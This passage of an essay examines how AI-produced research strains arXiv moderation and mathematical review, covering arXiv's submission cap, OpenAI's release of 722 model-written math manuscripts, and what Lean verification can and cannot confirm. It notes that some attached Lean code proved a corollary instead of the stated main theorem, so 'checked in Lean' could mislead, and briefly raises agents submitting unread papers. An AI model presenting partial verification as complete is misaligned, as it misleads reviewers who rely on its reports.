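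In Grove's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, Reese Richardson, a specialist in research integrity, says that a paper on arXiv can now bring status in itself in fields like AI. The article also cites a study, co-written by arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers on four preprint sites in 2025 alone. Richardson doubts that punishments would work at that scale.

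The October limit doesn't depend on detecting AI. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and that moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. AI removed that limit, so arXiv set its own as a stopgap while its staff improve the moderation tools. Rejected papers count toward the limit of two, which gives authors a reason to send their best work first. Lawford saw the same advantage in quotas.

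Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, the first month under the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit has not visibly slowed growth, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

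As at DataFusion, a limit per person does little to hold down a total that comes from so many people. At two papers each, 21,000 people could send 42,000 a month. telescoper (2026) points out that the rule also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. A group of ten could send 20 papers a month. The limit might still help if the worst offenders now take up less of moderators' time. Figures on rejections and waiting times would show this better than the total does.

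Avasthi (2026), who disclosed using Claude to draft the criticism, objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to the hours volunteers can spare. A researcher whose agents run analyses overnight may honestly produce more than two good papers a month. The objection is fair, but removing the limit wouldn't give moderators more time. The researcher in this example still chooses the questions and judges the results, so the papers are not the work of an unattended agent.

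Nearly all the evidence from arXiv concerns people like this, or people who use AI and don't check the result. arXiv's policy allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets the site's standards. There is no count of papers that an agent wrote and submitted without a person reading them. Requiring an endorsement from an established author should make it harder to submit such papers from a new account, but it wouldn't stop an agent that uses its operator's account.

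### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Even good papers can create a lot of work for other people when they arrive in a large batch. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems in mathematics and related subjects. They were on GitHub, so arXiv's moderators didn't have to process them, but mathematicians still had to find out which results were right, what they meant and how to use them.

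Much of the work was very valuable. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One paper concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It was the first to rule out zeros in an entire strip of the region where mathematicians had been unable to exclude them. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes one mathematician as saying that a human who did this would receive "an instant Fields Medal".

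OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in one paper, and the other two relied on its construction. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

Other papers were hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), described a senior colleague who found a favorite problem among those solved and tried to read the paper. He said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". If the proof is correct, rejecting it would have been a serious loss, but an editor with a full queue can't spend weeks on every unreadable paper in case it turns out to be important.

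Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. More than half of the papers, about 400, had no computer-checkable proof. If an expert needed a week to check each of those, checking them all would take almost eight years of full-time work.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that many people mocked the line, and imagines the mathematician G. H. Hardy saying it to the self-taught genius Ramanujan. The complaint makes more sense if it is about checking the work, since maintainers also receive correct contributions that they never asked for and have no time to review, though Aaronson is right that nobody should need permission to prove a theorem.

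OpenAI chose the problems and published the results under its own name, so the agent acted with its operator's knowledge. Mathematicians knew whom to contact about mistakes, and the company withdrew the faulty papers within a day.

### How much checking a computer can do

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and the computer checks every step. If the code passes, the proof is correct for the theorem as written in Lean, but someone still has to check that this is the theorem the paper claims to prove.

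It is easy to misstate a theorem in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so this version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person who knows Lean can spot this error quickly, and Lean would not accept a proof of the false statement. The greater danger is a statement that is true but easier to prove than the one in the paper.

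At best, this saves a lot of reading. The paper on the zeta function has 199 pages, but its main theorem is nine lines in Lean and uses a standard definition from Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked. A mathematician who trusts Lean and Mathlib can therefore read those nine lines to find out whether the result is true.

In the worst cases, a theorem's statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of which aren't in Mathlib yet. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. Running the check can also require a lot of memory. When Anthropic produced 13 million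 lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a much larger one.

For OpenAI's release, the saving was substantial but incomplete. About 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, came with a checked proof of a corollary instead of the main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did. By mid-November people had not finished comparing the other statements with the papers, although the author had no reason to expect mismatches.

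Computer checking also moves some of the work to people who can write good definitions, and they are scarce too. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome AI's help in putting mathematics into Lean but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. Checking a proof by computer also doesn't explain it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to find many uses for the new ideas if they understand them, which still requires reading the papers.

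Authors can check their work before anyone else sees it. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician, uses AI to verify his own papers in Lean. His *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) links to instructions that others with a subscription to a leading model can follow. A journal could ask for Lean verification with each submission, much as Baltes and colleagues want bug fixes to come with tests. Reviewers would then only have to check the statement and decide whether the result was interesting. This would help much less outside mathematics and software, because no program can confirm that a laboratory experiment took place.
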